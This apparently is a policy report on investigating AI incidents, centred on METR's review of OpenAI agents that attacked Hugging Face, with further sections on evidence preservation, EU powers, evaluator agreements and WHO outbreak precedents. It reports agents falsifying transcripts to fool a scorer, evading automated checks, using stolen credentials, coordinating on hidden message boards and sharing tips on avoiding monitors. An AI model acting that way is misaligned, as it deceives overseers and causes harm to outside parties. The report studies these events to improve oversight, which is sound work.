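### Agents falsified some of the records

Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents' reasoning suggests that the entries were meant to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and METR saw little sign of attempts to deceive people.

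The 7% is probably too low, as METR acknowledges. Its search missed at least one falsification that the investigators already knew about, and a more skilful one would be harder to detect. METR argues that if agents had succeeded at large-scale falsification, it would expect to have found moderately severe cases too, and it found none. That is reasonable evidence against a large hidden problem, provided that the agents improved gradually and left traces as they did.

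METR learned of the successful falsifications only on its third visit, after its earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have published an analysis of selected transcripts without knowing that agents had tampered with some of them. An international body should therefore be wary of agreeing to a single short visit, even when the host is cooperative.

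### The investigators relied on a model that took part

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 typical novels. To read them all, each of the three investigators would have had to get through more than 500 novels' worth of text a day. Instead, they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

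METR warned of three problems, the first of which was ordinary error. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to catch these mistakes, and they expect that others remain. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

The model also judged the agents it was studying too leniently. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

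METR's third concern was that GPT-5.6 Sol might lie, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident and had knowingly cooperated with others in forbidden activity. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

The investigators could not have covered this much material in six days without AI, so a future body will probably have to rely on it too. It could reduce the risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis and having people read a random sample of transcripts in full. The company under investigation may object to a rival's model reading confidential records. The body would also need its own computing budget to avoid depending on gifts from that company.

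### What the investigation could answer

METR gave at least preliminary answers to all seven questions.

It identified the two models and their approximate shares of the activity. It also reported that the agents had been told to use only one specified vulnerability and that they would fail if they used another route. Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt. METR reconstructed the order of events in some detail, but had to estimate the times of individual actions. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 of them.

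METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to others. METR also found that agents often tried to get around automated checks, but it found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

The most valuable answer was about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had written that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have just submitted their flags.

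METR's finding relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, but their messages to one another and the projects they worked on also support it.

The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. Some expressed ethical doubts, and one declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR concluded that ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way, which left many agents with no honest way to succeed. The agents also had large budgets and many days to look for another way.

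METR could not determine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own investigation partly answers the last question. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some received rewards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The technical report adds that OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet. Both facts suggest that training taught the agents some of what they did in July, but no outsider has tested this explanation. METR did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of METR's work.

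METR's agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned fixes. A government deciding whether the company could safely resume such tests would probably care about these as much as about the agents' reasoning.

### Were the terms too narrow?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they called for a US federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. On 9 September, Sen. Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether it had refused the investigators anything they requested, and whether the investigators had seen the agents' prompts and coordination logs for the whole period.

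Events soon after publication strengthened the case for a wider scope. In early September, a group of independent researchers reported that AI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). Within days, volunteers were finding more such sites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Blumenthal's letter cites the researchers' suggestion that the company had known of the wiki by June. The questions that METR's agreement had left out included whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern.

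METR said it accepted the limits because it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about serious incidents. If an investigation goes badly for the first company that invites one, the next company may not share its records. METR wrote that this concern had influenced "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions. It accepted no payment apart from the free computing credits.

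This admission is to METR's credit, but it also supports the critics. Even an honest investigator has a reason to go easy on a company if it hopes to be invited back. The report's wording and emphasis may be somewhat more favorable to OpenAI than they would have been if METR had a legal right to return.

The voluntary route was fast and produced far more information than any known official demand had by then. The investigators arrived eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and published four weeks later. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena only in the week they published. But when Rep. Casar requested logs, OpenAI instead pointed him to material that was already public, including METR's report, according to his office. A company can thus point to a voluntary investigation when others ask for the underlying evidence.

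METR also obtained better terms over time. It said in its drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI responded by supplying more. OpenAI may have preferred extra visits to a published report with that caveat, or it may have wanted a better analysis. Either way, the approach depended on a developer willing to be persuaded. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other assessors more regular access, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

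### What a body would have had without an invitation

An international body with no access to OpenAI could still have confirmed the intrusion, its dates and the intruder's route with Hugging Face's help. Hugging Face published a post-mortem on 29 July that, as Forlini notes, contained code and evidence from its own systems. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence would have pointed to OpenAI. The body could also have searched the public web, as the volunteers did, and found agents discussing their methods on the wiki. But only the agents' own statements and some circumstantial evidence would have linked those agents to OpenAI.

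An outside investigator without access to OpenAI's records would have lacked nearly everything that METR added. The message board and the transcripts were on OpenAI's computers. Without them, the investigator could not have counted the agents, read their instructions, found the falsified entries or discovered that the agents had identified the attack as out of bounds. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish this level of detail. If the company had kept the records to itself, its first explanation, that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, might still be accepted.

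## How can investigators examine logs and model weights without exposing secrets?

OpenAI had some good reasons not to let METR take its records away. A developer's files contain secrets that have nothing to do with the incident, and the most valuable of these are usually the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. Someone who stole a copy could run it without paying for the training and remove its safeguards. Notes on training methods would help competitors. Transcripts may include users' medical questions or company files, and after a hack they may include whatever the agent stole from the victim.

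These secrets can also leak from outside investigators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

A government may object to an examination even when the company does not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and stayed in force for more than two weeks. During that time an international body could not have sent a team that included foreign nationals to examine those models without an exemption from the US government.

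Five arrangements could reduce these risks, and a body could combine them.

| Arrangement | What investigators learn | What stays protected | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve records and freeze the model version | Nothing yet | Everything, because the files stay with the developer | The developer, to keep the right files |
| Reading room on the developer's premises | The raw records | Copies do not leave the building | The developer, to show everything relevant, and the investigators, to keep secrets |
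| Queries to a frozen copy | How that version behaves | The weights | The developer, to connect the right version |
| Secure computing environment | Agreed results, such as counts | The raw records of both sides | The chip maker and whoever checks the program |
| Deposit with a third party | Nothing until someone opens it | The contents, if encrypted | The depositary and the holders of the keys |

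### Preserving the evidence

A duty to preserve records has to come first, because the other arrangements are of little use once the records are gone. When a credible report arrives, the developer stops routine deletion and saves the exact model version, its settings and the software around it. The developer can still take a dangerous model out of service, as OpenAI did with its research model.

Saving only the latest version of a model may not be enough, because investigators would need checkpoints (copies the developer saves during training) to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

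User data is harder to handle. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They suggest longer periods where agents make financial decisions, use people's accounts or view weapons-related material. They would also limit which customers can have an agreement that the developer stores none of their data.

Keeping more data reduces the privacy of people who had no part in any incident. In May 2025 a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the company objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. An investigating body could avoid much of this problem by limiting each request to the accounts, dates and model versions that the incident report concerns.

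Existing law offers little help. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found none that fully sets out what a developer or operator must preserve when someone stops an AI system.

The EU AI Act has rules that would help preserve evidence for investigators. Under Article 73, a provider that reports a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Article 19 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. But in June 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

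General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol fall under different rules. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep every version of their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This documentation includes details of the training process and energy use, so investigators could not use it to find out what an agent did on a particular day.

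### Fixing the records with a hash

A hash function lets a developer keep its logs secret and still prove later that it has not changed them. It is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its fingerprint, or to construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

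Suppose a developer discovers on 21 July that one of its agents has escaped from a test. The log has 10,000 entries, and entry 6,120 records the agent logging in to another company's server.

1. On 21 July the developer computes the hash of the log file and sends the 64 characters to the international body, which records the date. The body learns nothing about the contents.
2. The developer keeps the original file.
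3. In November investigators visit the developer, compute the hash of the file themselves and compare it with the one from July.

The result depends on when entry 6,120 went wrong.

| What happened to entry 6,120 | Do the hashes match in November? |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed it | Yes |
| An employee deleted it in September | No |
| An employee deleted it on 20 July | Yes |
| The agent wrote a false entry during the incident | Yes |
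| The logging software crashed and never recorded the login | Yes |

The hash therefore detects the deletion in September but not the earlier faults. A mismatch does not show which entry changed or why. Saving the file in a different format would also change the hash, so the developer has to keep the original file unchanged.

This limitation would have mattered in the Hugging Face case. A hash taken on 21 July would have matched the transcripts that agents had already falsified. METR could have used a hash of OpenAI's copy of the message board to check that OpenAI had not altered the copy since it was hashed, but not to check whether the agents had tampered with the board itself.

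Developers can narrow the gap by routinely lodging hashes of their logs, before anyone suspects an incident. Each hour, the developer would hash the new entries together with the previous hour's hash. An employee would then have less than an hour to change an entry unnoticed. This would cost very little money and reveal almost nothing about the logs, so it seems reasonable to ask of developers even if they refuse everything else. The hashes would not reveal events that the software never logged. To find those, investigators need a second set of records, such as the victim's.

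A variant called a Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one entry and keep the rest secret. The developer hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains, and lodges that hash. To prove later that an entry was in the log, the developer shows that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. For the 1.2 million entries on OpenAI's message board, this would take 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The developer also has to add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise work out short entries by hashing likely guesses.

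Lodging a hash also fixes the contents of the logs before the sampling test for missing records, so the developer cannot invent entries to match the sample.

Investigators can use a hash to confirm that stored weights are unchanged, but not that those weights were running on the servers during the incident. A hash also does not prevent a developer from losing the file.

### Reading rooms and controlled queries

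In a reading room, a few approved people examine the records on the developer's premises and leave without copies. METR worked roughly like this at OpenAI, and inspectors at chemical plants accept comparable limits, called managed access. This is probably the best arrangement for open-ended questions, because investigators can follow up on unexpected findings.

If the developer supplies the computers for the inspection, it can log each search and learn what the investigators suspect. The international body could instead bring its own computers and let the developer wipe them at the end of the visit. The body and the developer should also agree beforehand on what the investigators may write down, or they will end up arguing over secrets on the day the investigators leave.

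Investigators need the model itself to run experiments. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers build custom interfaces for serious incidents, with technical support, so that investigators can query the version involved and see some or all of its internals. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Such an interface, cut off from the internet, might have let METR run the experiments it could not do on OpenAI's research model.

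The developer could connect the wrong version of the model, by mistake or on purpose. Investigators can guard against this by checking the model against transcripts from the incident, token by token. A hash of the weights, submitted soon after the incident, would also help if investigators can watch the developer load the file. Developers will want to limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers can train an imitation of the model. A few thousand runs should be plenty for most incidents, even to catch a rare behaviour.

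### Comparing records that neither side may read

Sometimes both sides have confidential records. A bank that suspects a developer's agent of breaking into its systems may not want to show the developer its server log, and the developer may not show the bank its other customers' transcripts. They can compare the log and the transcripts in a secure computing environment, a machine whose processor keeps data encrypted in memory and signs a statement identifying the program it is running.

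Suppose the bank has logged 40,000 requests from the intruder. The bank, the developer and the body agree on a short program that searches the developer's logs for each request. Each side reads the program to make sure it outputs only the number of matches and a list of the bank's unmatched requests. The bank and the developer then load their records in encrypted form, and each releases its key only after checking the processor's signed statement. If the program reports 39,200 matches, investigators have 800 requests to ask about, and neither company has read the other's files.

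The companies have to trust the maker of the processor. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in such processors, particularly when they had physical access to the machine, so the machine should be kept somewhere that neither company controls. The program also cannot verify that the developer loaded all its logs, although a hash submitted earlier can be used to check whether the loaded logs are the same ones that were hashed.

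Even harmless-looking results can reveal secrets if investigators run too many queries. If they count the sessions that mention a certain illness, then repeat the count without one customer, the difference shows how many of that customer's sessions mentioned it. The body would need to limit queries or have a person review the results before release.

This approach suits narrow questions that investigators can write as a program, so it would have been a poor way to discover that agents were faking records.

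### Deposit with a third party

A developer could also deposit an encrypted copy of its logs or weights with a third party, such as a national laboratory or a specialist company. Software suppliers already do this with source code, so that customers can get it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

It is better to split the key to the deposited evidence among the developer, the body and a court than to give it to the developer or the body alone. Any two of the three could then open the deposit together. If only the developer had the key, a thief who robbed the depositary would get nothing, but the developer could refuse to unlock the evidence. If the body had it, the developer would have to trust the body's security completely. With a split key, the developer could not destroy the evidence alone, or block access if the court sided with the body.

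Developers would probably agree to deposit logs long before they agreed to deposit weights. Weights are also useless to investigators without suitable chips and software, and a model that has hacked another company needs to be run in isolation. For most incidents, it would be sensible to deposit the logs and keep the weights frozen on the developer's premises.

### What the EU can compel

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the strongest legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. They cover documents, access, remedies and fines:

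- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
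- Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The fines apply to refusals and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a company would have a reason to search its logs properly before denying a rumour. Because the Commission can appoint outside experts, a group like METR could in principle do similar work under legal authority. These articles do not give the Commission a right to enter and search a developer's offices.

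The powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and two days after METR's first visit to OpenAI. The Act does not require the Commission to announce a request for documents, so outsiders may not learn whether it has sent one to OpenAI.

The reach of the powers in that case is also debatable, because OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack. The Act's rules apply to models on the EU market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. OpenAI could cite the exemption, and the Commission could cite the statement on systemic risk. The Commission may have the stronger argument, because an agent that hacks an outside company is hard to describe as purely internal, but access might still be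 slow.

Staffing is another constraint. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective oversight of AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. They also warn that agents make it less clear how responsibility is divided between the AI Office and national authorities.

An international body could not count on getting the files from the European Commission. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, but an international body may not qualify as such a regulator.

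### What the developers have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, whose tasks would include reporting incidents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company wrote that it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would have evaluators share evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace,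 and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier, more restrictive terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto their review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions.

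On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | Anthropic and METR, from October | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
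|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with full written reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
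| What the company can keep out of print | No veto | Staff statements that it will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | All results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them.

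Under a restriction like Transluce's on internal models, METR could have published little about OpenAI's research model in July. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. An international body could similarly publish a report and give a confidential version to a small group that the company does not choose.

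In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That rule would be bad for an incident inquiry, because an employee who noticed the warning signs may be especially unwilling to let the company know they contacted investigators.

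Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The point about authority is correct, but METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. An incident that exposed Anthropic to lawsuits would test this arrangement more severely.

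In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that evidence about risk should be public. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so readers of a confidential assessment have to rely on the assessors' judgment. Her argument is weaker for simple facts about an incident, because a second team can recount the agents or recompute a hash under the same confidentiality rules. Deciding whether training caused the behaviour takes much more judgment, and the training records that outsiders would need to check it are among those that developers most want to keep secret.

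## What can the WHO do when a government does not confirm an outbreak?

The World Health Organization can ask a government questions, and nearly every government has accepted a legal duty to answer them under the binding International Health Regulations. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission or force anyone to hand over a sample. Governments rewrote the regulations after SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread from China to other countries in 2003, and the new version came into force in June 2007.

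A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international health emergency. This applies whatever the origin of the event, including an escape from a laboratory or an infection caught from an animal. The regulations also cover outbreaks that the WHO hears about from other sources.

### From rumour to formal request

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO analysts look for signs of outbreaks in news, social media, official websites and messages from partners. They compare each report with other sources and with past trends. They may then discard it, watch the situation for up to about two weeks, or ask for confirmation. Often they first ask the WHO's own staff, who work in 147 countries and territories and know people at the health ministry.

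The formal procedure is in Articles 5 to 11 of the regulations:

1. The WHO collects information about possible outbreaks, including from unofficial sources.
2. Before acting on an unofficial report, it must "attempt to obtain verification" from the state concerned. It has to tell the state what it has heard, and may keep its source confidential only "where it is duly justified".
3. Within 24 hours, the state owes "an initial reply to, or acknowledgement of, the request". In the same period it must provide whatever public health information is available.
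4. The WHO "shall offer to collaborate" in assessing the danger. It can offer to bring in international experts for an assessment on site, but the state may decline.
5. If the state does not accept and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should share with other States Parties" what it knows, while taking the state's views into account.

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) marks each change that governments agreed in 2024. The main change to this procedure is in the last step, where "should" replaced "may". The WHO now needs a reason not to share its information with other countries, though "should" is still weaker than the "shall" that the regulations use for firm duties. States also "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO advised of events that are still too unclear to require notification. The 24-hour deadlines did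 not change. The amendments took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025.

In the regulations, "verification" means information that a state gives the WHO to confirm the status of an event, so the government under suspicion does the verifying. That government can meet the first deadline with a one-line acknowledgement, and it may truthfully have no other information yet. It has no deadline for accepting or refusing the offer of help, so it can delay the last step by saying that it is still considering the offer. The regulations contain no penalties for any of this.

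The WHO can still take some steps when a government stays silent. Article 11 requires it to send other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. The limits on sharing mostly protect what governments have reported, so the WHO can share a doctor's tip more freely than an official notification, although it must consult the government first. A government also cannot veto the declaration of an international emergency. If it and the WHO's director-general still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general can consult a committee of experts and then decide.

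### How often governments answer

The WHO learns more from unofficial sources in some regions than in others. In the Americas, national authorities were the first source for 94 of 118 events in 2023–24, according to the WHO's regional office (PAHO, 2024). WHO (2017) reported that its regional office for Africa found most events in 2016 through its own routine monitoring.

The WHO sent governments 255 verification requests in 2025 and got a response to 61% of them within 24 hours, according to its annual report, as summarised in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ramakrishnan complains that the report does not explain what happened to the other 100 or so requests. Governments could have answered them on the second day or never, which is a large difference during an outbreak.

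In 2020–21 the WHO's regional office for the Americas learned of 12 events from the media and asked the governments concerned about all of them, according to PAHO (2021). It received eight replies, after a median of 1.5 days, though one took 28. The other four requests, first sent between October 2020 and January 2021, were still unanswered when the office reported later that year. An average response time would leave out those four requests, a third of the total.

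Governments may have become faster at replying over the past decade. In 2016, governments in Africa, the Americas and Europe met the WHO's standard for timely replies less than half the time. But the 2016 and 2025 figures cover different regions and may count replies differently. The WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) also still noted delays in 2023.

### China, January 2020

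On 31 December 2019, the health commission of the Chinese city of Wuhan posted a notice on its website about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO staff found it there. The next day the WHO asked China to verify the reports. China replied on 3 January, a day late, that 44 people had pneumonia of unknown cause and that 11 of them were severely ill. The WHO published this on 5 January.

The procedure established that there was an outbreak, but other countries also needed to know what the virus was and whether it spread between people. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but the authorities did not release it. Foreign scientists got it on 11 January, when the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai let a colleague in Australia post it online without official permission. China shared its own sequences the next day but did not confirm until 20 January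 that the virus was spreading between people.

The WHO did not publicly accuse China of withholding information. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported, from recordings of internal meetings, that WHO officials had complained privately about the lack of data while praising China in public. They hoped the praise would bring more cooperation. Similarly, when METR investigated OpenAI, it did not want to discourage companies from sharing their records.

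The WHO did not try open criticism, so it is hard to know whether that would have worked better. Still, the most important early information came out through publication. The WHO got its first lead from a notice on a city website. Private requests had not produced an official release, but one followed within a day of a laboratory's decision to publish.

### Tanzania, 2019 and 2025

By September 2019, an ongoing Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 2,100 people. That month, the WHO heard from unofficial sources that a patient who had died in neighbouring Tanzania had tested positive for the virus. It also heard of a second suspected patient, who later tested negative, and on 12 September it heard of a third, a 27-year-old in a hospital in Dar es Salaam. The website Global & Disaster Medicine reproduces the WHO's account of these reports.

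The same day, the WHO announced that it was sending a technical team to look into the rumour (WHO, 2019). On 14 September the Tanzanian government formally replied that it had no cases of Ebola, but it did not say what else could have made these people ill, according to a WHO (2019) news release. The WHO asked several times for clinical details and laboratory results but did not get them.

The WHO issued a public statement on 21 September, which CIDRAP's *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* called unusual. Tanzania responded by summoning the WHO's representative in the country to explain it. Three days after the statement, a WHO spokesperson told reporters that the agency still lacked the information it needed to assess the risk, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*. International SOS's *WHO investigating cases of an unknown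 illness* (2019), an update for travellers and their employers, reported no new information on 2 October.

Publicity was worthwhile because it warned travellers and neighbouring countries, but it did not get the WHO the test results. No Ebola outbreak in Tanzania came to light afterwards. That makes the government's denial more believable but does not prove it, because one infected patient can die without infecting anyone else.

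The WHO moved faster in January 2025 than in 2019, when it took more than a week to publish a comparable notice. On 10 January 2025 it received what it considered reliable reports from inside Tanzania of a suspected outbreak of Marburg, a virus related to Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. Six people had fallen ill and five of them had died. The WHO alerted other governments through a secure website on 13 January and told the public on 14 January, by which time it knew of nine suspected cases and eight deaths (WHO, 2025).

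Tanzania's health minister denied any Marburg cases, according to Saudi Gazette's *Tanzania confirms Marburg virus outbreak after initial denial* (2025). On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan confirmed one. A mobile laboratory in Kagera and the national reference laboratory in Dar es Salaam had both found the virus in a patient's sample. Another 25 suspected cases had tested negative. The Star's *Tanzania finally confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease* (2025) noted that the president acknowledged only one death, although about eight people with suspected Marburg had died.

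The WHO's early figures were close to the final count. A later report from WHO (2025) listed two confirmed and eight probable cases, all fatal. The probable cases had no laboratory confirmation, so even the official total is based mostly on symptoms and contact with other patients.

The public notice probably helped prompt the president's announcement six days later, since the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, travelled to Tanzania and stood beside her as she made it. But there are other explanations. The minister's denial may have reflected negative tests on the first samples, in which case a later positive test would have changed the government's position anyway. Tanzania also had a different president than in 2019, and her government had already confirmed a Marburg outbreak in the same region in 2023.

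### Finding the cause of a pandemic

A laboratory can confirm an outbreak with a good sample from one patient. To find out how the outbreak began, investigators have to reconstruct what happened before it was detected: who fell ill first, which animals they had touched, and what nearby laboratories were working on. For COVID-19, most of that evidence was in China.

In 2020 WHO member states asked for a study of where the virus came from. The WHO negotiated the terms with China, and in January 2021 a team of international scientists travelled to Wuhan to work with an equal number of Chinese colleagues. The team stayed four weeks and spent two of those weeks in quarantine. Chinese scientists had done much of the underlying work before the team arrived, so the visitors mainly reviewed existing analyses.

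The joint report, published in March 2021, rated four explanations. It called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". On the day of publication, Tedros said that the assessment of the laboratory theory had not been extensive enough and that the team had told him it had difficulty getting raw data. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, complained that the study was late and lacked access to complete, original data and samples.

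Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international scientists, later told the Danish broadcaster TV 2 how the two sides had agreed on the report's wording on laboratories. His Chinese counterparts at first did not want the report to mention the laboratory theory. They agreed to include it on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it. Readers of the report could not have known this, and would reasonably have taken "extremely unlikely" as a purely scientific judgment. A joint investigation gives the host country a say in the conclusions as well as in access.

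The WHO then proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected it in July 2021. The WHO instead set up a standing committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose conclusions did not need China's agreement. SAGO reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested that the virus had passed from animals to humans, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it needed. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

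The two groups were missing different pieces of the evidence.

| Question | What the scientists asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Who fell ill first, and how? | The joint study's international members wanted individual records for 174 patients from December 2019 | A summary |
| How was the virus changing early on? | SAGO wanted hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients | Nothing from this request |
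| Could infected animals have been on sale? | SAGO wanted more detail on the animals in Wuhan's markets | Not the detail it had asked for |
| Could the virus have come from a laboratory? | SAGO wanted information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories | Nothing that let it test the theory |

China's government disputes this account. In an April 2025 white paper, it said that it had shared its information openly and that the search for the origin should turn to other countries, including the United States.

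One episode suggests that some useful data did exist. In early 2023, scientists outside China noticed genetic data that Chinese researchers had uploaded to a database. It came from swabs taken in early 2020 at the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. The swabs showed genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the places where the virus was also found. After the foreign scientists contacted the Chinese researchers, the data disappeared from the database. Tedros said that China should have shared it three years earlier. The data did not prove that the animals had the virus, but it was the kind of evidence the joint study had needed.

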